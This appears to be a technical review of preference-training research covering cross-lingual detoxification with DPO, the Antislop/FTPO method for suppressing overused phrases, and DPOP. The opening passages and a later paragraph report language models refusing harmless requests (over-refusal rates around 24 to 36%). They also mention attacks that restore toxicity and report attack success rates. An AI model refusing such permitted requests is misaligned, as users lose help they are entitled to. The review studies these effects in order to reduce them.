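They ran the experiment to compare optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into changes to the weights. Their new optimiser keeps a shared running average of the refusal and general-instruction gradients, along with a separate correction for each. They say it mitigates over-refusal, but its over-refusal rate of 28.1% was no better than the 28.0% from simply adding the two losses. Changing how the optimiser combined the objectives made little difference compared with the jump in over-refusal that the refusal examples had caused.

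A model that refuses more harmless requests isn't always better protected. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 35.6% of the harmless prompts, while Vicuna after Safe Unlearning refused 24.0% and was far harder to attack. As Zhao and colleagues trained Gemma for longer, it often became both harder to attack and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Most of the protection came in the first of the ten passes, so a developer who stopped there might have had most of the safety benefit but more over-refusal than necessary.

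## English toxicity training tested in other languages

In the refusal experiments, the harmful answers in training and testing were in the same language, so they could share many words as well as a subject. Testing in another language removes most of the overlap in words. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train multilingual models to prefer harmless English text to toxic English text, then measured toxicity in 17 languages and found that it fell steeply on average.

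### Six models and one set of English pairs

The training data are 24,576 pairs that Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built to study a single English model in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. Each prompt is a sentence from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation is GPT-2's default output, and the dispreferred one is its output when a classifier steers it towards toxicity. Unlike in the experiment on replies to online comments, nobody marked individual words, so the flagged span is the whole continuation.

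Li and colleagues trained six open models. They updated all the weights of the two smallest. For the other four, they used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here less than 2% of the total.

The test prompts came from RTP-LX, a collection of about 1,000 prompts that professionals translated from English or wrote to provoke toxicity specific to one culture. Each model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for every prompt. Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity. The 17 languages are those that Perspective covers, including English, but a single language can explain only a small part of the average changes below.

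| Model | Prompts with any toxic continuation, before → after | Average toxicity score | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 0.121 → 0.028 | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 0.122 → 0.033 | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 0.139 → 0.054 | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 0.142 → 0.061 | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.801 → 0.756 |
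| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 0.184 → 0.063 | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.803 → 0.743 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 0.150 → 0.062 | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.781 → 0.660 |

The first column of results is a strict measure, because a prompt counts as producing toxic text if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. The larger models improved less, but this may have little to do with their size. When the researchers trained the smaller BLOOM model with QLoRA for the same number of steps, it also stayed more toxic than the fully trained version.

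Perplexity rose by 13–37%. Part of that rise may be harmless, because about 40% of the prompts already contain toxic words, and a polite continuation of an abusive sentence is less predictable than an abusive one. Higher learning rates reduced toxicity further and raised perplexity more. Diversity fell most in Aya-23, where the share of distinct word pairs dropped by 15%, and hardly changed in BLOOM.

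Li and colleagues also tested the larger BLOOM model on three multiple-choice benchmarks in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. No score fell by more than 0.1 points, and some rose slightly. On MMLU, however, the model scored only 27–29% before training, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little knowledge to lose.

### How an English penalty could reach Spanish words

The proposed explanation concerns neurons, the units in the layers that process each token's hidden vector $x$ between attention steps. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it activates, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the hidden vector in proportion to that activation:

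$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \phi(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

The function $\phi$ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero. Each value vector makes certain words more likely whenever its neuron is active.

Suppose each unit of a neuron's activation raises the score of the English word "idiot" by 1 and the Spanish "idiota" by 0.9. If English training cuts the activation from 3 to 1 in both languages, the scores fall by 2 and 1.8. Compared with a word the neuron doesn't affect, "idiot" becomes 7.4 times less likely and "idiota" 6 times, though the training data contained no Spanish. This transfer requires the neuron's key to respond to toxic contexts in both languages and its value vector to promote toxic words in both.

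Li and colleagues looked for such neurons in mGPT:

1. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden vectors, to recognise toxic English comments. It was right 94% of the time on held-out comments. About 90% of the comments were harmless, so answering "harmless" every time would have done nearly as well.
2. They ranked the value vectors of all 196,608 neurons by their similarity to the probe's direction and kept the top 100.
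3. Of these, they kept the 36 whose neurons were active on average while the model continued toxic English prompts.
4. They listed the words that each of the 36 value vectors promotes most.
5. They measured the 36 neurons' activations on prompts in all 17 languages, before and after DPO.

Several value vectors each promoted words on a single theme in many languages. For example, one promoted words for sex in English, Spanish, Malay, Russian and Arabic. Before DPO, the neurons were active on toxic prompts in many languages, and afterwards their average activation was lower in every language.

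"Toxic" is a loose label for some of the 36 neurons. The researchers could not name a theme for at least ten of them, and the themes they did name included exclamations and gangster culture. One neuron that they classed as sexual promotes ordinary words for girls and women in about a dozen languages, and another promotes "gay" and "lesbian" alongside pornographic terms. Suppressing these neurons could make a model less likely to mention such groups. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists the loss of legitimate identity-related expression as a persistent risk of this kind of training.

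### The causal test

Li and colleagues changed the neurons' activations directly to test whether the neurons produce toxic text or are only associated with it. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons, without any training, reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. They also raised the activations of four sex-related neurons while the model completed "I want to". The continuation changed from "be a doctor" to something obscene, and the same intervention had the same effect in Chinese, French and Spanish.

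This is good evidence that neurons found with English text can drive toxic output in other languages, but weaker evidence that DPO works by suppressing them. The researchers chose how much to change the activations, possibly by much more than DPO does, and they describe no comparison in which they changed 36 unrelated neurons by the same amount. A closer test would set each neuron to the activation it has after DPO.

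### A few toxic neurons or small changes everywhere

Lee and colleagues had already studied how DPO reduces toxicity in English, using GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. Training lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 and raised perplexity only from 21.7 to 23.3. It barely changed the model's weights, including the toxic value vectors, which would still have promoted insults if activated.

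DPO changed the hidden vector that reached the toxic neurons. Many neurons in earlier layers each shifted this vector slightly, and together they moved it away from the region that activates the toxic neurons. Most of these earlier neurons had small negative activations, so their value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift they produced. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it. They could restore the toxicity without retraining by making a handful of toxic neurons activate more easily.

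Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the changes are small and widespread, but they dispute how much the toxic neurons matter. In the original model, they replaced the activations of chosen neurons with those neurons' average activations after DPO, then measured toxicity with the Detoxify classifier. All the prompts were in English.

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
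|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons replaced | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All neurons that moved away from toxicity replaced | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved the output away from the toxic direction, and the others moved it towards it.

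Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons into four groups by whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. DPO lowered the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away from it. Earlier work had considered only neurons with toxic value vectors and positive activations. The four groups together roughly match DPO, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers included every neuron that moved in the right direction and left out those that moved in the wrong one.

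They also tried to imitate DPO without training, by changing the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, which shows that very small changes can be enough if they all shift the output in the same direction. However, the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text than they did after DPO.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment on the same English pairs, with results somewhere between these accounts. DPO changed the neurons most aligned with toxicity and those most opposed to it more than any others, and hardly changed neutral neurons. This confirms that the opposing neurons matter, but the change looks less evenly spread than Yang and colleagues suggest.

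DPO again roughly halved toxicity on new prompts, from 0.513 to 0.224 in GPT-2 medium and from 0.486 to 0.244 in Gemma-2B, without lowering Gemma's MMLU score. NPO did almost as well in GPT-2 (0.230) but much worse in Gemma (0.439). Attacks on the trained models restored much of the toxicity in GPT-2 and less of it in Gemma, which fits the view that DPO leaves the ability to produce toxic text in place.

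These results weaken the claim by Li and colleagues that transfer between languages is due to the suppression of their 36 neurons. Those neurons may have a strong effect when their activations are changed by a large amount, yet contribute little to what DPO does. Transfer could still work in a similar way if languages share a toxic direction inside the model and training moves hidden vectors away from it. Toxicity should then fall in all of those languages, whether the movement depends on 36 neurons or 200,000. Testing this would require repeating the replacement test in a multilingual model with prompts in other languages.

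### Predicting transfer from sentence retrieval

Both accounts allow the benefit to vary by language. In mGPT, the percentage reduction in toxicity was largest in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, and smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues reasoned that a change learned from English would carry over to another language only if the model represents both languages similarly.

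They measured this similarity with bilingual sentence retrieval. They recorded the model's hidden representations of 200 toxic prompts that exist in every language. For a Korean prompt, for example, they then searched the English prompts for the one with the closest representation. Retrieval accuracy is the share of prompts for which this search finds the correct translation, averaged over the model's layers.

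Retrieval accuracy correlated with the percentage fall in toxicity across languages. The correlation coefficient was 0.73 for mGPT, 0.78 for Llama 2, and 0.59 and 0.66 for the smaller and larger BLOOM models, so retrieval accuracy accounts for between a third and three-fifths of the variation between languages. A developer can measure it with a few hundred translated sentences before any preference training, to see which languages are likely to need their own data.

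The correlation doesn't show that similar representations cause the transfer. The four languages that improved least in mGPT also had the least text in its original training data, and the languages that improved most share many words with English. With only 17 languages, these possible causes are hard to separate. Czech uses the Latin alphabet, and both Czech and Hindi are Indo-European, like English, so the amount of training text may matter more than script or language family.

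### Later tests with other data and methods

*Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports results that at first seem to contradict the idea that detoxification transfers from English. The researchers fine-tuned Aya Expanse, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, on 300 harmless sentences in one language and measured toxicity in seven, on a scale from 0 to 100. Average toxicity started at 23.1. Training on Spanish lowered it by 10.4 points and training on German by 9.3, while training on English raised it by 2.0.

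But English training also raised toxicity in English, by 1.4 points, so there was no improvement to transfer to other languages. The method doesn't penalise toxic text, since the model was never trained on examples of it to avoid.

Transfer may also depend on the task. Li and colleagues note that earlier researchers found little transfer between languages when they trained models to refuse malicious instructions. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) includes DPO as a baseline and reports uneven results for harmful requests to Qwen-3-8B. With DPO, the attack success rate fell from 22.2% to 15.6% in Bengali, rose from 19.7% to 23.2% in Javanese, and stayed at 94.9% in Swahili.

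*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports much better results from fine-tuning on refusals and ordinary answers in several languages, followed by DPO on the model's own outputs. Results improved almost as much in languages absent from training as in those included. The fine-tuning also increased refusals of harmless requests, substantially in Olmo and slightly in Apertus. DPO reversed this increase completely in Apertus but only partly in other models.

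Studies of newer models support the idea that languages partly share internal features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) finds that some toxicity features in Qwen models are common to several languages, mainly in the middle layers, and that the overlap varies between language pairs. Features found in English still worked to a useful degree in other languages. *SEDATE* (2026) reports a shared core of neurons that respond to aggression, and *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) studies shared neurons involved in refusing harmful requests.

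Unlike toxicity, social bias seems to involve largely separate neurons for each language. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found this pattern across four languages in three models. Stereotypes vary between cultures more than sexual insults do, so penalising biased text in English might transfer less well to other languages. None of these studies repeats English-only DPO on toxic text, and the broad results for that method come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

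### What could have transferred, and what the classifier can miss

The English words in the training data can't explain the results. Some Spanish or Dutch insults are similar enough to English ones to share tokens, but most Chinese, Arabic and Korean insults aren't. The training must have changed something more general. The same seems to have happened when penalties on harmful answers reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions.

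The training may have changed the model's style as well as its toxicity. The preferred continuations all follow sentences from Wikipedia, and some of the published examples read like news reports. After DPO, mGPT continued a violent English threat with a quotation that ended "she said, according to the release", and continued the Spanish version with a sentence in which a president confirmed the deaths of some young people. A model that has learned to continue abuse as if it were a news report would score well in every language, perhaps without having learned to avoid insults in conversation. A few examples can't show how common this is, and continuations of 20 tokens leave little room for the abuse to resume.

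All the toxicity scores in the multilingual DPO experiment come from Perspective. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) compared two classifiers on five small models and concluded that relying on one systematically underestimates toxicity. A constant underestimate wouldn't affect the percentage reduction much. The greater danger, as with the replies to online comments, is that the model shifts to insults the classifier misses. Perspective probably misses more of these in languages where it had less training data.

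Perspective also determined which languages the researchers could test, and all 17 have at least a moderate amount of text available for training. The reduction was smallest in the languages where mGPT had seen the least text, so languages with even less would probably benefit less. Li and colleagues did not analyse toxicity specific to particular cultures. An insult that depends on caste, a local political dispute or a regional slur may have no English counterpart in the training pairs. RTP-LX contains prompts written to provoke such text, and separate scores for those prompts would be a harder test of transfer than the average over all prompts.

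## Suppressing thousands of overused phrases with Antislop

A program can find a stock phrase by searching for its words, whereas measuring toxicity takes a classifier, which may miss some insults. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) used such searches to train language models against up to 8,000 overused words and phrases at a time. Many readers recognise these words and phrases, such as the name "Elara" and "barely above a whisper", as signs of machine-written fiction. Their training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), targets only the token where each phrase begins, to make the phrases rare without making the rest of the writing worse.

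### How the researchers chose the phrases

They collected 2,000 stories from each model, using writing prompts from Reddit, and compared how often each word or phrase $p$ appeared there and in human writing:

$$\rho(p)=\frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

Antislop took human frequencies for single words from the software library wordfreq, and those for phrases of two or three words from Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books. It left very common words out of the phrases, so "voice barely above a whisper" counts as "voice barely whisper".

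In stories by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human text, and "shimmered" was 2,882 times as common. The researchers made a separate list of overused words and phrases for each model. Gemma's list of 2,000 entries has 1,000 single words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases. The lists overlap heavily, and "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the 67 models compared.

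The ratio determines which phrases go on the list, but the training isn't designed to match the human rate. A 90% cut would leave "Elara" about 8,500 times as common as in human writing, while a word that the model overused fivefold would end up at half its human rate.

### Backtracking and the training pairs

The simplest way to block a phrase during generation is to ban its first token. But if the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", this also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat". With 8,000 entries banned this way, Gemma's writing score fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

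The Antislop Sampler, which Paech and colleagues built to avoid this, acts only once the model has written a complete phrase:

1. It checks the text for listed phrases as the model writes.
2. When it finds one, it returns to the position where the phrase began.
3. It multiplies the probability of the phrase's first token at that position by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1.
4. It discards tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one, then draws again from the rest.

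At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase, and writing quality rose slightly. But it may have to backtrack hundreds of times in one text, and this cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 entries on the list and by 96% with 8,000. A model trained to avoid the phrases doesn't have this slowdown.

The sampler also produces the training data. Each time it backtracks from an overused phrase, the pipeline saves the text before the phrase, the token that began it (the rejected token) and the other plausible tokens at that position (the alternatives). In the published settings, the pipeline keeps only examples with at least four alternatives. It also drops many examples for the most frequent phrases, which would otherwise dominate training.

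Every alternative competes with the rejected token in the same context, which isn't true of most words in an ordinary preference pair. Training raises the probability of several alternatives because a single one could become the model's next overused choice.

The penalty on "voice barely above a whisper" falls on "voice", so it also affects harmless continuations such as "voice cracked".

### The three parts of the loss

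Let $a_j$ be the score that the model gives token $j$ before the softmax, and $a_j^{\text{ref}}$ its score in the reference model. Let $r$ be the rejected token, $C$ the set of alternatives, and $\Delta_c=a_c-a_r$ the lead of alternative $c$ over the rejected token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FTPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_T\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\lambda_N\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

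The preference term pushes each alternative ahead of the rejected token by a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=\frac{\sum_{c\in C}w_c\log\big(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\big)}{\sum_{c\in C}w_c},\qquad w_c=\min\!\Big(1,\max\!\Big(0,\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\Big)\Big)$$

The weight $w_c$ falls to zero when the alternative reaches the margin, which at the default $m=2$ means it is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token. The formula divides by the total weight, so it concentrates training on the alternatives still below the margin and has no effect once they have all reached it.

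The other two terms tether the scores to the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\max\big(|a_j-a_j^{\text{ref}}|-\tau,\,0\big)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\big(a_j-a_j^{\text{ref}}\big)^2$$

$T$ contains the rejected token and its alternatives, and $N$ contains the rest of the vocabulary. Tokens in $T$ can move by up to $\tau=0.5$ without penalty, and beyond that the penalty is weak, with $\lambda_T=0.05$. For tokens in $N$, the penalty applies to any movement, with $\lambda_N=0.4$.

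Paech and colleagues train the model with a penalty that keeps its token scores (logits), rather than its probabilities, close to their original values. Probabilities must sum to one, so lowering one token's probability raises those of others. A KL penalty would treat that rise as drift and push the other tokens' scores to compensate.

The tether on the other tokens averages over the whole vocabulary, so it is strong only when many of their scores move together. If a single unlisted token's score rises by 2 in a vocabulary of 250,000, the loss increases by only 0.000006. The tether therefore protects against general drift but can do little to stop one unlisted cliché from becoming more common.

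### A princess who needs another name

In the paper's example, a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", and the alternatives are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The paper gives no probabilities, so the starting values in the table are invented. The table also adds "Elowen", another stock fantasy name, which nobody has listed.

The FTPO column applies the average score changes that Paech and colleagues measured in one run: alternatives rose by 1.23, rejected tokens fell by 3.93 and all others fell by 0.26. The last column shows the minimal update that is the goal of Targeted Negative Training.

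| Next token | Before training | After FTPO | Minimal update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara (rejected) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Freya | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Isolde | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Nadia | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Madelyne | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Elowen (unlisted) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| All others | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

"Freya" and "Isolde" have now passed the margin, while "Nadia" and "Madelyne" are still slightly short of it. The preference term will stop completely when "Madelyne" reaches the margin too, whereas DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would still be pushing that pair apart at 72% of its initial strength.

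The table also shows why the number of alternatives matters. If "Freya" were the only alternative and the scores changed by the same amounts, its probability would rise to 0.57 and it would become the model's most likely name.

FTPO gives nearly all the freed probability to the alternatives, so "Elowen" gains much less than under the minimal update. But the pipeline takes its alternatives from tokens that are already likely under the model, and it can't detect a cliché that is missing from the list. If "Elowen" were among the alternatives, training would raise its probability to 0.17.

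### Suppression and writing quality

The researchers compared FTPO with DPO on the same single-token examples, though DPO can use only one alternative per example. For Gemma, they trained only the last five layers and the output layer. They stopped training when the model ranked the alternatives above the rejected token in 85% of cases.

In the table, suppression is how much less often the listed phrases appear. GPT-5 scored the writing quality of 1,000 stories, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored longer stories of about 30,000 tokens. Diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model set at 100.

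| Model and training | Suppression | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 12B:** original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 entries | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
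| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |
| **Mistral Small 3.2:** original | 0% | 72.9 | 56.0 | 100 | 81.2% | 90.0% |
| FTPO, 1,000 | 89.5% | 74.6 | 58.4 | 102.1 | 81.1% | 89.5% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B:** original | 0% | 64.3 | 36.8 | 100 | 80.1% | 92.9% |
| FTPO, 1,000 | 66.4% | 63.2 | 35.6 | 99.7 | 79.9% | 92.3% |

FTPO's advantage is clearest in writing quality. On Gemma, DPO lowered the quality score by 4.8 to 13.2 points (the paper's text gives 6 to 15), while FTPO stayed within about a point of the original score. In long stories, where repetition can build up more, DPO lost 15 to 24 points and FTPO lost at most 4. With 8,000 entries, DPO also reduced diversity by a quarter.

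The difference in suppression is about 10 points with the two shorter lists but only 2 with the longest. Outside fiction, FTPO lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 3.1 points with 2,000 entries, but oddly that loss disappeared with 8,000. The published settings for the 2,000-entry list allow at most 12,000 training examples. If the same limit applied to the longest list, each entry had far fewer examples, which might explain both the smaller loss of knowledge and the weaker suppression.

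Llama was more easily damaged by preference training and tended to become repetitive, so the researchers trained only its output layer. This kept the damage small but limited suppression to 66%. They report no DPO results for Llama or Mistral, so the comparison between the two methods covers only one model.

DPO's poor scores also depend partly on the settings. In a separate experiment with 1,000 entries, its writing quality began to drop sharply once the model ranked 40% of the examples correctly, and the main comparison trained it well past that point. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 reduced the loss of quality to less than 1%, but suppression was then only 74.7%, compared with 94.4% for FTPO, so DPO left four to five times as many of the listed phrases in place.

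Other developers have since applied FTPO to models that get stuck repeating themselves. According to SourcePulse's *antidoom by Liquid4All*, their pipeline marks the token that starts a loop as rejected and trains the model towards coherent alternatives.

### What happens without the margin or the tether

Paech and colleagues also trained Gemma with parts of the loss switched off or strengthened. This time, they trained until the model ranked 95% of the examples correctly or the data ran out. The last three columns give the average change in score for each kind of token.

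| Version of FTPO | Writing quality | Suppression | Alternatives | Rejected | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 67.9 | 84.5% | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
| Margin raised from 2 to 16 | 19.6 | 98.2% | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |
| No tether on target tokens | 39.7 | 94.5% | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
| Tether on target tokens eight times as strong | 69.7 | 55.9% | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |

With a margin of 16, which effectively disables the cut-off, training kept lowering the probabilities of rejected tokens until the model's output collapsed into single repeated words. This model still had the best suppression in the table, because output that repeats one word rarely contains a listed phrase.

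Without the tether on target tokens, writing quality fell by 42%. (The paper's text gives 71%, but that figure matches the run with the larger margin.) The scores of all tokens fell together in the run without the tether, which by itself doesn't change any probabilities. But relative to the average of the other tokens, the alternatives rose by only 0.26, compared with 1.49 under the default settings, while the rejected tokens fell by 5.14, compared with 3.67. Training met its objective almost entirely by suppressing the rejected tokens, with little gain for the alternatives. DPO has the same tendency when it produces likelihood displacement.

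The strong tether preserved quality but prevented much of the learning. The model reached only 74% on the training examples, and more than 40% of the listed phrases remained. These runs show that the margin and the loose tether are both necessary. None tested FTPO with a single alternative, so we don't know how much of FTPO's advantage over DPO comes from using several.

### New prompts and phrases the user asks for

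The penalty transferred to new prompts. None of the 1,000 prompts in the main test appeared in training, and the results were similar on 96 prompts from a separate creative writing benchmark. But all of these prompts asked for fiction, and the researchers note that overused phrases differ between kinds of writing.

Suppression can also block words that the user needs. An essay on tapestry weaving, for example, needs the word "tapestry", even if the model normally overuses it. Paech and colleagues tested for this problem by asking for short stories that used a listed phrase exactly three times. With $s=0.4$, the sampler removed 90% of listed phrases from ordinary stories but still allowed them fully on request.

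In the paper's example, "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. With $s=0.2$, the sampler cuts the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only a twentieth as likely, so the filter for implausible tokens discards it and the sampler writes "Tapestry" anyway.

Antislop reports that FTPO also lets a model use listed phrases when the context requires them. The selection of training examples may help, because it requires four alternatives at each position and so excludes positions where only one word fits.

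### Related forms and unlisted synonyms

Paech and colleagues did not test whether FTPO makes unlisted near-synonyms more common. They compiled a new list of overused phrases from the trained Gemma's stories, and this list was closer to the lists for human authors than any other model's was. But the comparison uses the ranking of phrases, so a model with unusual new clichés might also look less like other models.

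The Antislop pipeline can run extra rounds to catch phrases that replace the banned ones. These rounds search the new output for phrases that have become overused since the first ban and add them to the list. In the published settings for the 2,000-entry list, however, every quota for later additions is zero, so that run could not have added any.

Earlier work on translation shows that a model trained to avoid certain words can easily produce other forms of them. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model to translate English into Czech while avoiding a list of words supplied with each sentence. The model avoided 91% of the listed forms. But Czech words have many endings, and another 25% of the listed words appeared with a different ending, so about a third of the words the model should have avoided were still there.

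To prevent this, the researchers trained another model with word stems in the lists instead of full forms. The share of listed words that appeared in their exact form rose from 9% to 22%, and the share that appeared in any form rose from 34% to 39%. The researchers count the narrower gap between the two shares, 17 points instead of 25, as an improvement, but it narrowed only because more exact forms appeared. Translation quality also fell, from 38.5 to 36.9 BLEU.

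English has fewer word forms, so a long list can include most of them. "Flicker", "flickered" and "flickering" are all among the words models overuse most. Synonyms and broader habits of style are harder to list. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes an AI companion whose prompt banned poetic language and named specific words to avoid. Those words were 9 to 15 times rarer than in text the companion wrote without the instruction, but some of the poetic style remained. For example, words related to sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages it initiated, compared with 3.5% of users' messages, though its messages were also about twice as long. The ban was in a single model's prompt, so these results don't show how a trained penalty would behave.

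### Character names after the training

The best evidence on replacements after FTPO comes from character names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, compared Gemma 3 27B with a version trained with FTPO. Their measure doesn't depend on a list of overused names. It is the probability that two characters drawn at random from all of a model's stories share a name:

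$$\text{SR}=\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of characters with name $i$ and $N$ is the total number of characters. A replacement that becomes overused therefore counts against the model just as the original name did.

FTPO lowered this probability from 0.091 to 0.044. "Elara", which the original model had used 42 times in about 200 stories, dropped out of the three most common names. "Tiber" remained the most common but fell from 68 uses to 47, and "Flora" entered the top three with 15. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that new names become more common as FTPO suppresses the listed ones. That may be true, but the increase was too small to offset the reduction, since the overall probability more than halved. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few names could be due to chance.

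Displacement was stronger when each model was prompted to avoid its 20 most common names. Under this ban, the FTPO version named 51 characters "Fitzwilliam". Averaged over 19 models, the ban lowered the part of the measure due to familiar names from 0.070 to 0.002, but the part due to new names rose from 0.002 to 0.014, undoing about a fifth of the improvement. The new names were also less natural. In English stories, the share that appeared in a US register of real names fell from 52% to 20%.

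The researchers expect that banning one phrase will make similar ones more common, such as "glimmer" replacing "shimmer", but they haven't tested this. They measured how often stories began with the same four words. The FTPO version of Gemma halved this repetition in English, but its most common Spanish opening was as frequent as before. Training against toxicity in English had much broader effects, reducing toxic text in all the other languages tested. FTPO's examples involve particular words in English stories, and its tethers hold most other scores in place, so it may not teach the model anything general enough to carry over to Spanish.

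## Penalising the model's default answer, and what negative training contributes

The Antislop researchers needed a list of overused phrases before they could penalise any. Sun proposes Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization (DPOP), which penalises the model's default answer and so needs no list, detector or human label to identify the target. The reference model generates this answer for every training prompt, and training penalises it while also using the usual preference pair. DPO-Positive, an unrelated method, is also abbreviated DPOP.

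DPO penalises the stored rejected response, which another model may have written. If the model being trained was already unlikely to give that response, making it even less likely changes little that a user would see. The default answer is the one the model gives under greedy decoding, so penalising it acts directly on the model's behaviour.

### When the penalty applies

The reference model writes the default answer $y_g$ once, before training. The loss for one prompt is

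$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,g\,f(r)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}(y_g),\qquad r=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

The gate $g$ is 1 when $r$ is negative, meaning the model still assigns a higher likelihood to the rejected response than to the preferred one, and 0 otherwise. When $g$ is 1, the weight $f(r)$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the best version, $f(r) = -r$, so the penalty is strongest on the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly.

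The gate and DPO measure a pair differently, because $r$ does not depend on the reference model. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses start with log-probabilities of −150 and −120, and training moves them to −145 and −135. DPO's margin, which is relative to the reference model, has risen from 0 to 20, and with $\beta=0.1$ the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in its gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. But the rejected response is still more likely by 10 log units, so the gate stays open with a weight of 10.

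Length also affects the gate, since $r$ compares whole responses. A 300-token response with an average token probability of 0.6 has a log-probability of −153, while a 200-token response at 0.5 has −139. If the longer one is the preferred response, the gate opens even though the model gives its tokens a higher average probability. Some pairs may therefore trigger the penalty only because their preferred response is long.

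### Unlikelihood, NPO and SimNPO inside DPO

Sun tested the method on the chat models Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B using AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. SimPO and AlphaDPO are variants of DPO that use the average log-probability per token. SimPO requires a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, while AlphaDPO adapts the margin to each pair.

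| Loss | Llama, length-controlled | Llama, raw | Gemma, length-controlled | Gemma, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
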